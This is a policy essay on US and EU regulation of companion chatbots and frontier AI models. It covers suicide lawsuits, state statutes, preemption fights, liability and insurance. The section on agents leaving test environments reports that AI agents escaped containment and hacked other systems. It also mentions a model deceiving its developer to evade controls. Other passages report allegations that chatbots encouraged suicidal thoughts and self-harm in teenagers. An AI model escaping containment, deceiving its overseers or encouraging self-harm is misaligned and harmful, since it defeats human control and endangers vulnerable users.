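Companion chatbots are AI systems that people talk to as friends, partners or confidants. Millions of Americans, many of them children, were using these chatbots before any state had written rules for them, so families who blamed one for a death could rely only on general law. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026. New York and California had already passed statutes on companion chatbots by then.

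### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Character.AI lets people chat with characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after long, intimate conversations with one of these characters. She alleged that the app caused his death.

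The second case concerns a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them about those thoughts. They sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

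| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public |
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority restricts Replika, another companion app, citing risks to children |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
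| May 2025 | New York enacts a companion chatbot law; the judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, which takes effect on 1 January 2026 |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
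| 7 January 2026 | Garcia and the defendants agree to settle in principle |
| 3 February 2026 | A court combines the Raines' case with 11 others and pauses them |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI |
| 15 October 2026 | Garcia's case formally ends |

Garcia's case never reached trial, and the terms of her settlement are not in the public court record. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), but took nine months.

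The Raines' case is still at an early stage. OpenAI supported combining it with the other suits, and the Raines opposed this (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). Combining the cases saves courts from deciding the same questions a dozen times, but it has delayed the Raines, who sued first. The latest reported step came in August, when a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

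### Product, speech and causation

Character.AI mainly argued that its app isn't a product and that the First Amendment's free speech protections bar the claims. It didn't rely on Section 230. Judge Anne Conway ruled on both arguments in May 2025.

On the first, Moen reports, the judge held that the app is a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Her ruling didn't extend to the ideas the chatbot expressed. Judges in the social media cases have drawn a similar line between design and content, but it is harder to draw for chatbots, because a design choice such as making the chatbot flatter its users reaches them only through what it says.

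On the second, according to AEI, a free-market think tank, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, Courthouse News reported, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model qualify.

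FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that she failed to appreciate what this means for free expression. The worry is reasonable, since a state that could punish any chatbot output could punish political answers too. But a chatbot's user may tell it directly that they are in danger, which a listener can't do with a song. A court could protect most output and still require a company to respond to that warning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, cautioned that early rulings like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Because the case settled, nobody will learn how it would have ended.

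Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the death might have happened without the chatbot. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, except in cases such as when the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that ChatGPT kept responding to him.

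Both sides can make such precise claims because the conversations still exist, and the parents could read what the chatbot had told their son. The records make it easier to show what the company could have noticed, though they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### How well the lawsuits worked

| Months from the death to | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit | 8 | 4½ |
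| The first ruling on the legal claims | 15 | None after almost 20 |
| The signing of SB 243 | 19½ | 6 |
| The end of the case | 32, by settlement | Still open |

Garcia's case was quick by the standards of American litigation but slow for the industry, since ChatGPT didn't exist three years before she sued.

Companies reacted much faster than courts. Character.AI announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. It took another year to make its largest change, ending open-ended chat for under-18s, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. OpenAI set out planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls about a month later.

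That change was also incomplete. The Kentucky Attorney General, who is suing the company, says children could still use other features, including one for setting up romantic stories between chatbots. The change was voluntary, and a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a new owner could reverse it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

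The earlier safeguards may not have worked well. Newly unredacted parts of Kentucky's complaint describe conversations from 2025, after Garcia had sued, in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi couldn't reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after Character.ai had added more protections (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

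The lawsuits made chat logs and allegations public, but few internal documents. Conway's ruling allowed discovery to proceed, but the case settled before a trial could make the results public. In its inquiry, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The agency can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The orders imposed an information duty, but only on the few companies the FTC selected.

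Few of the people harmed could realistically sue. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites state figures showing that Character.AI holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The reported private suits over Character.AI and ChatGPT number in the dozens at most, though an unknown number of other families may have settled without suing. Five of the eight cases in the original request to combine the ChatGPT suits concern deaths, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A teenager who became lonelier or slept badly would struggle to prove why, and the likely damages would be too small for any lawyer to take the case.

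State governments can fill part of this gap because they don't need an injured person who is willing to sue. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida brought a similar suit in June. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

### A defendant that ran out of money

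Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how the judgment-proof problem can arise even for a famous company. The company was worth more than $1 billion in 2023, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that took Character.AI's founders and dozens of its employees (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Two years later, Character.AI listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each in its bankruptcy filing (KSL, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*).

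Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs.

The winning bids total a little over $52 million. An investment firm's subsidiary would take over the app for more than $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, so people harmed earlier would generally have to seek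 a share of the proceeds instead of suing the buyer. The families who settled had also sued Google, which could easily pay, but someone harmed by a start-up without a rich partner might recover very little.

Pressure from state attorneys general, who tried to block the sale over children's privacy, led the company to say it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer.

### How common the harm is

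In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. About a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, which covers everything from odd remarks to dangerous ones.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, and the conversations may have helped some of them.

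The best experiment so far is only partly reassuring. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Outcomes differed fairly little between the assigned versions. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, and it didn't include children.

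There is evidence of benefits too. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) studied 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were existing users describing their own experience, so the result is suggestive at best.

Nobody yet has a good estimate of how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, and counting deaths among users wouldn't provide one. Americans of high-school age die by suicide at a rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year. If each of Character.AI's 2.1 million accounts for minors belonged to a typical teenager of that age, about 190 would die by suicide in an average year even if the app had no effect.

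### The statutes and what prompted them

New York's law requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243 goes further:

- A chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which the operator must publish.
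- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to stop it producing sexually explicit images.
- From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.
- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

The law's minimum award makes smaller harms worth suing over, though a plaintiff must still show an injury. Its definition of a companion chatbot is probably broad enough to cover ChatGPT. Its main weakness is that the duties towards children apply only when a company "knows" a user is a child, so a company that doesn't check ages may avoid them.

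On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.

Legislators were most likely responding to the death of a named child, with the chatbot's messages set out in a public complaint. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and almost four months before Conway ruled. New York's law also preceded her ruling, and OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal conversations two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243. Court findings and good data on prevalence therefore can't explain either law. Garcia also campaigned for SB 243 and testified to the US Senate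 in September 2025. The Belgian case of 2023, which involved an adult abroad and no American lawsuit, produced no comparable response.

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that internal Meta guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within days.

### Did anyone need to wait?

People who favour waiting can find support in this history. Less than a year after the first major suit, California enacted a law that deals with problems described in the complaints and leaves the chatbots on the market for adults who value them. Some of the problems were also hard to foresee. OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a lawmaker writing rules in 2022 would probably not have thought of that.

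Critics answer that, even before a child died, it was foreseeable that suicidal children would talk to a chatbot posing as a friend. Italy's regulator had identified the risk to minors a year before Setzer died, using existing data protection law. A referral to a crisis line is also easy to add, and Character.AI announced one on the day Garcia sued. Requiring it earlier would have had almost no downside.

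The critics are right that basic precautions should have been required from the start. A death is irreversible, children can't meaningfully accept the risk, and the fix was obvious. Their argument is weaker for design details, such as how a chatbot should behave after hundreds of messages, which companies could learn only from use. A sensible law in 2022 would have required a crisis protocol and reports of serious incidents, and left most other rules until those reports came in.

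## Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise fears of much greater harm than a chatbot's bad advice. One might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a huge cyberattack, or it might escape its developer's control. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), a developer could probably have released a similar model to everyone, without warning, and broken no law.

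In the United States, developers don't need permission to train or release a frontier model, though some states make them publish safety plans and report certain accidents. Much of the theory supports regulating sooner, because a catastrophe could be irreversible and cost more than any company owns. The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would prevent a catastrophe.

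### From promises to published plans

AI companies began with promises that no regulator could enforce. In July 2023, seven of them told the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable.

The Biden administration then proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes, but none objected to the basic idea. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

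California, New York and the EU have since turned much of what companies promised into rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international measures by the think tank CSIS, finds four that recur: writing a safety framework, publishing it, testing for dangerous capabilities, and reducing the risk.

| Rule | What developers must do | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | How much risk to accept; whether to hire an outside auditor; whether to release the model |
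| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
| EU Code of Practice, published in 2025 | Send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model; assess four named risks; report serious incidents | How much risk to accept, unless the AI Office objects; whether to sign the Code |

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for ignoring its own plan, but a company with a weak plan can comply easily. New York's legislature went further and passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to remove that ban.

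The EU Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The Act also lets the European Commission order a model off the EU market, but California's SB 53 doesn't give anyone in the state that power.

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That may not help, because releasing a dangerous model can be legal.

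### Agents that left their test environments

Failures inside AI companies soon tested these rules. In a July 2026 press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had just got out of its developer's test environment and reached systems it was never supposed to access. According to Reuters's account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, left test environments and hacked other systems.

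Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that hacked another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer might therefore go unreported. A law meant to give warning of catastrophes should cover near misses, as the 2004 spaceflight Act does.

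In October, The Next Web relayed a report that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg now reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Act is weakest during testing, when these failures happened.

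This evidence weakens one argument for waiting. The NIH could relax its genetic engineering rules partly because researchers could keep early experiments contained, and AI developers have not always contained theirs. The evidence does not show that a model could kill thousands of people.

### The fight over state laws

Many people who want federal restraint also want Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws so that companies don't face fifty sets of rules. The proposals differ mainly in what they offer in return.

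| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Bar enforcement of most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five | None | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge them in court and withhold broadband money | None | Partly carried out |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Block laws on developing models for three years | Published frameworks and outside audits | Its sponsors introduced a revised bill in July |
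| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Block state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus licensed verifiers and emergency orders | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Override some of them | Periodic outside evaluations | Under revision |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill, as the Center for American Progress recounts. House Republican leaders then considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Winter and Bullock say that no earlier Congress had tried to block nearly all state laws on a new technology before deciding on a federal approach. They add that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress probably wouldn't have reversed the moratorium or replaced it with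 federal rules soon.

President Trump tried to do part of this without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that by April, agencies had not produced the documents the order required on broadband funding and on when consumer protection law overrides state rules. The Justice Department had more success against Colorado's AI law, which concerned discrimination rather than catastrophe. Jung writes that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day the department intervened, and a court fully blocked enforcement three days later. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Jung, a lawyer at the pro-market group TechFreedom, thinks preemption will need a bipartisan compromise.

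In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft bill that would replace some state AI rules with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. States could still regulate how people use AI. People could still sue under the common law, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

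Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state protections into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the harm from its sweeping preemption of state laws would outweigh the benefits of the rest.

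### Who could stop a model?

The sponsors responded with the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which narrows the preemption and adds a power to stop dangerous models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts heavier duties on companies that spend more.

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical incident within 72 hours. Any loss of control counts, whether or not it hurts anyone.
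- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report on risks from models they use internally.
- Those that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also give a licensed verifier continuing access to their records. The verifier judges whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

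The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

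The bill has two weaknesses. It lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections, which DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes, and it lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. Winter and Bullock describe how quickly such limits can become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop, thresholds that officials can't lower will fail to cover some models that have them.

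Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to block a model than the FRONTIER Act would. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court first, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the government but wouldn't need a licence, and the companies they evaluate could pay them.

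Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A court can sometimes act within hours, so the delay from going to court may matter less than the burden of proof. The government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

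Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a translation of existing proposals for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law (Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal*). After criticism in October, the company said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

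The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. It will lapse in early January if this Congress doesn't pass it. According to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which could bring a federal standard.

### Can liability reach a catastrophe?

Relying on existing law works only if lawsuits make developers careful. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, makes the best argument for using liability this way, though he wants to change liability law. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so a legislature may write safety rules that are far too strict or far too weak. Strict liability doesn't require settling that disagreement first. A company that must pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to find the best precautions itself, including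 ones that no regulator has thought of.

Ordinary negligence law wouldn't achieve this. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the model at all. He compares this to a car accident case, where the judge asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close part of this gap. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities. If neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have foreseen this, the original developer would have to pay. The victim would need to show only that the agent's conduct would have been unlawful if a person had done it. This is a good rule for fraud and other ordinary harms.

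Liability works much less well for catastrophes because, as Shavell's model implies, a company has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond its own assets. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company expects to pay at most $100 million. A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the danger would save society $5 billion but the company only $50 million, so the company would skip it. Courts may reduce the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair.

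In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company's AI does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. These damages would account for the catastrophe that didn't happen, so the company would pay for the risk before an actual catastrophe left it unable to pay.

This works only if near misses are common enough. In the example, the company must expect to pay about $10 billion a year, but no single award can take more than the $100 billion it has, so it would have to face about a one-in-ten chance each year of losing a near-miss case. In general, near misses must be more common than catastrophes by roughly the ratio of the catastrophe's harm to the company's assets, which here is 100 to 1.

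American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $1 billion of damage, the limit would be about $9 billion, less than a tenth of what the example requires. A jury would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts disagree about that. Even so, smaller punitive awards for escaped agents could make developers take containment more seriously.

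Some proposals would weaken liability instead. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). He is right to object because, in Shavell's terms, light rules combined with immunity can be much worse than the same rules without it.

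### What insurance can add

Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims but would give developers a reason to be less careful, since insurers would pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting companies, charging riskier ones more, refusing to cover the riskiest and making each company bear part of its own losses.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. Companies already have a reason to avoid harming customers, who can leave, but they have no such reason to protect a stranger who might die in a pandemic. He also finds other problems in frontier AI that insurers might correct, including overconfident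 founders and a race for market share.

Insurers have also failed at this job. Some have set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. It would forbid developers to insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would encourage a few large developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so they would have a reason to watch one another. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the study.

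The insurer could still run out of money, as AIG did. An AI mutual might have only five or six members, and their models could all share the same flaw. Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability at about $16 billion. Insurance for AI catastrophes would therefore be more useful for its inspections than for its payments. A government could also require those inspections directly, as the FRONTIER Act would.

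### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate later. They call this "radical optionality". They assume that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that its dangers are very hard to predict. They also assume that it will have military uses that eventually require government oversight, and that governments need years to prepare. Their main proposals are:

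- Make developers report sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest, then add independent audits.
- Protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.
- Pay for more government testing. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.
- Let agencies update the definition of a frontier model, and consider rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs.
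- Hire more experts than current work requires, and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.

The only radical part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth its cost if the other 5% might help such an enormous change go well. That argument would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so a government can't use it to choose between them. It has to choose because skilled staff are scarcer than money and can't work on everything.

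Another objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting duties and testing are hard to abuse and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because of the danger of abuse. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use national security powers to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Faegre Drinker reported that Anthropic won a preliminary victory in court in March 2026.

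Leaving those powers out weakens the plan, though, because well-informed officials can do little in an emergency if none of them may stop a model. Winter and Bullock themselves say Congress is too slow to grant the power at that point. The FRONTIER Act's orders are a reasonable compromise because they expire quickly and a court can review them, but they would still give a political appointee considerable power over a company.

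### Existing law only, or licences now

Existing law alone is hard to defend for frontier models, because liability can't cover the largest harms. Supporters of relying on existing law often point to nuclear power, where strict regulation made clean energy expensive and left people breathing more polluted air. Winter and Bullock accept much of this history, and also mention a 1992 American law on home music recording that personal computers soon made obsolete. But they reply that nobody would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. Even Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, accepts precaution where catastrophic harm is likely and immediate.

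At the other extreme, some people want a licensing system like the one for new drugs, in which a developer must prove a model safe before releasing it. Sunstein's exception for catastrophe supports special precautions, and there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to examine each one. Winter and Bullock object that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a war. These are good arguments against stopping development, but they are much weaker against tests that delay a release by a few weeks.

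A better objection to general licensing is that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. A drug trial measures what a medicine does to patients, but a safety test can miss abilities that a model shows only later. A regulator that demanded proof would in effect ban new models, while one that accepted whatever tests developers already run would add little beyond what an audit provides. It therefore makes sense to delay general licensing until the tests improve.

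That reasoning doesn't apply to protecting model weights from theft, which is a better-understood problem. An inspector can check the locks, access controls and networks involved. Theft is also irreversible, because a developer can't recall a copied file or make a thief install its safeguards. Winter and Bullock recommend voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts. But they say that a government loses much of its control over a model once a foreign power has the weights. If the aim is to keep options open, the government should make minimum security compulsory now for the most capable models.

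## A test for new AI risks

Restraint has largely lasted in two of the seven cases, American biotechnology and private spaceflight. In the other five, legislatures or courts have reversed at least part of it. The table compares the cases. It uses nudification apps to represent the EU AI Act because the EU first covered them mainly with a labelling rule and later banned them.

| | User posts online | Engineered crops (US) | Space passengers | Derivatives | Nudification apps (EU) | Companion chatbots | Frontier models |
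|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious for individuals | Feared illness; actual harm mostly financial | Death of people on board | Financial crisis | Serious for individuals | Death of a user | Catastrophe |
| Reversibility | Partial | Good for most crops | None after a crash | Partial, at great cost | None once images spread | None after a death | None in the worst case |
| Visibility of harm | Often hidden in company files | Good where someone tests | Immediate | Poor before 2008 | Often hidden from victims | Good for deaths, poor for milder harm | Partial; companies hold the evidence |
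| Traceable injurer | Host yes, author often not | Usually | Yes | Only for parties to a contract | Often anonymous or abroad | Yes, though causation is disputed | Uncertain |
| Ability to pay | Good for large hosts | Mostly good | Insurance covers people on the ground | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor in the worst case |
| Correlation of losses | Moderate | Mostly low | Low | High | Low | Moderate | High |
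| Consent of those exposed | Users partly, targets no | Mostly none | Written | Traders yes, public no | None | Adults yes, children no | None |
| Remedies | Immunity for hosts | Lawsuits and agency powers | Waivers for passengers, lawsuits for others | Contract claims only | Hard to use | Ordinary lawsuits | Lawsuits, too small for the worst case |
| Outcome | Narrower since 2018 | Restraint lasted | Restraint has lasted so far | Reversed in 2010 | Reversed in 2026 | Reversed in two states in 2025 | Partly reversed since 2025 |

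In both cases where restraint lasted, people could usually see the harm and tell who had caused it, and most failures stayed local. Strong advance rules also remained for related activities. Agencies reviewed most new crops, and the FAA licensed every launch.

Severity doesn't separate the two groups, since a space passenger can die. Consent doesn't either, since passengers signed forms but most shoppers never agreed to eat engineered food.

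Companion chatbots do not fit the pattern well. Chat logs made the harm unusually visible and the company was easy to identify, yet New York and California passed laws within a year of the first major lawsuit. Waiting is safer when harm is visible, partly because legislators can act sooner.

Regulatory restraint isn't necessarily wise just because it lasts. Private spaceflight's record is still too short to show whether restraint was the right choice there. In 2006, before the financial crisis, the decision not to regulate derivatives would also have looked like a success.

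Seven chosen cases can't prove a rule. These cases are well known because something notable happened in them, and the table leaves out the many products that nobody regulated or complained about. The table also uses eight features to explain only seven outcomes. If every yes or no in the table had been decided by coin toss, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one feature separated the two groups perfectly. The questions below therefore rely on the economic theory as much as on the cases.

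### Six questions

| Question | Bad answer | Effect | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one event be catastrophic or irreversible? | Yes | Disqualifies | Duties on the activity itself |
| Would anyone notice the harm and trace it? | No | Disqualifies | At least an information duty |
| Could victims sue and collect? | No | Weigh | Minimum awards, insurance or public enforcement |
| Would failures strike many people at once? | Yes | Weigh | Reports on who relies on the same system |
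| Do after-the-fact remedies exist in practice? | No | Disqualifies | Restore the remedy or regulate |
| Would a rule written now aim at the right thing? | No | Weigh | A narrower rule, or information duties only |

A disqualifying answer means that a government shouldn't leave the risk entirely to existing remedies, but licences or bans aren't always necessary. If the only problem is that nobody can see the harm, a duty to report it may be enough.

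The first question is whether a single event could do permanent damage too large for anyone to repair or pay for. Individual deaths still matter a great deal, especially when the victims are children and a precaution is cheap.

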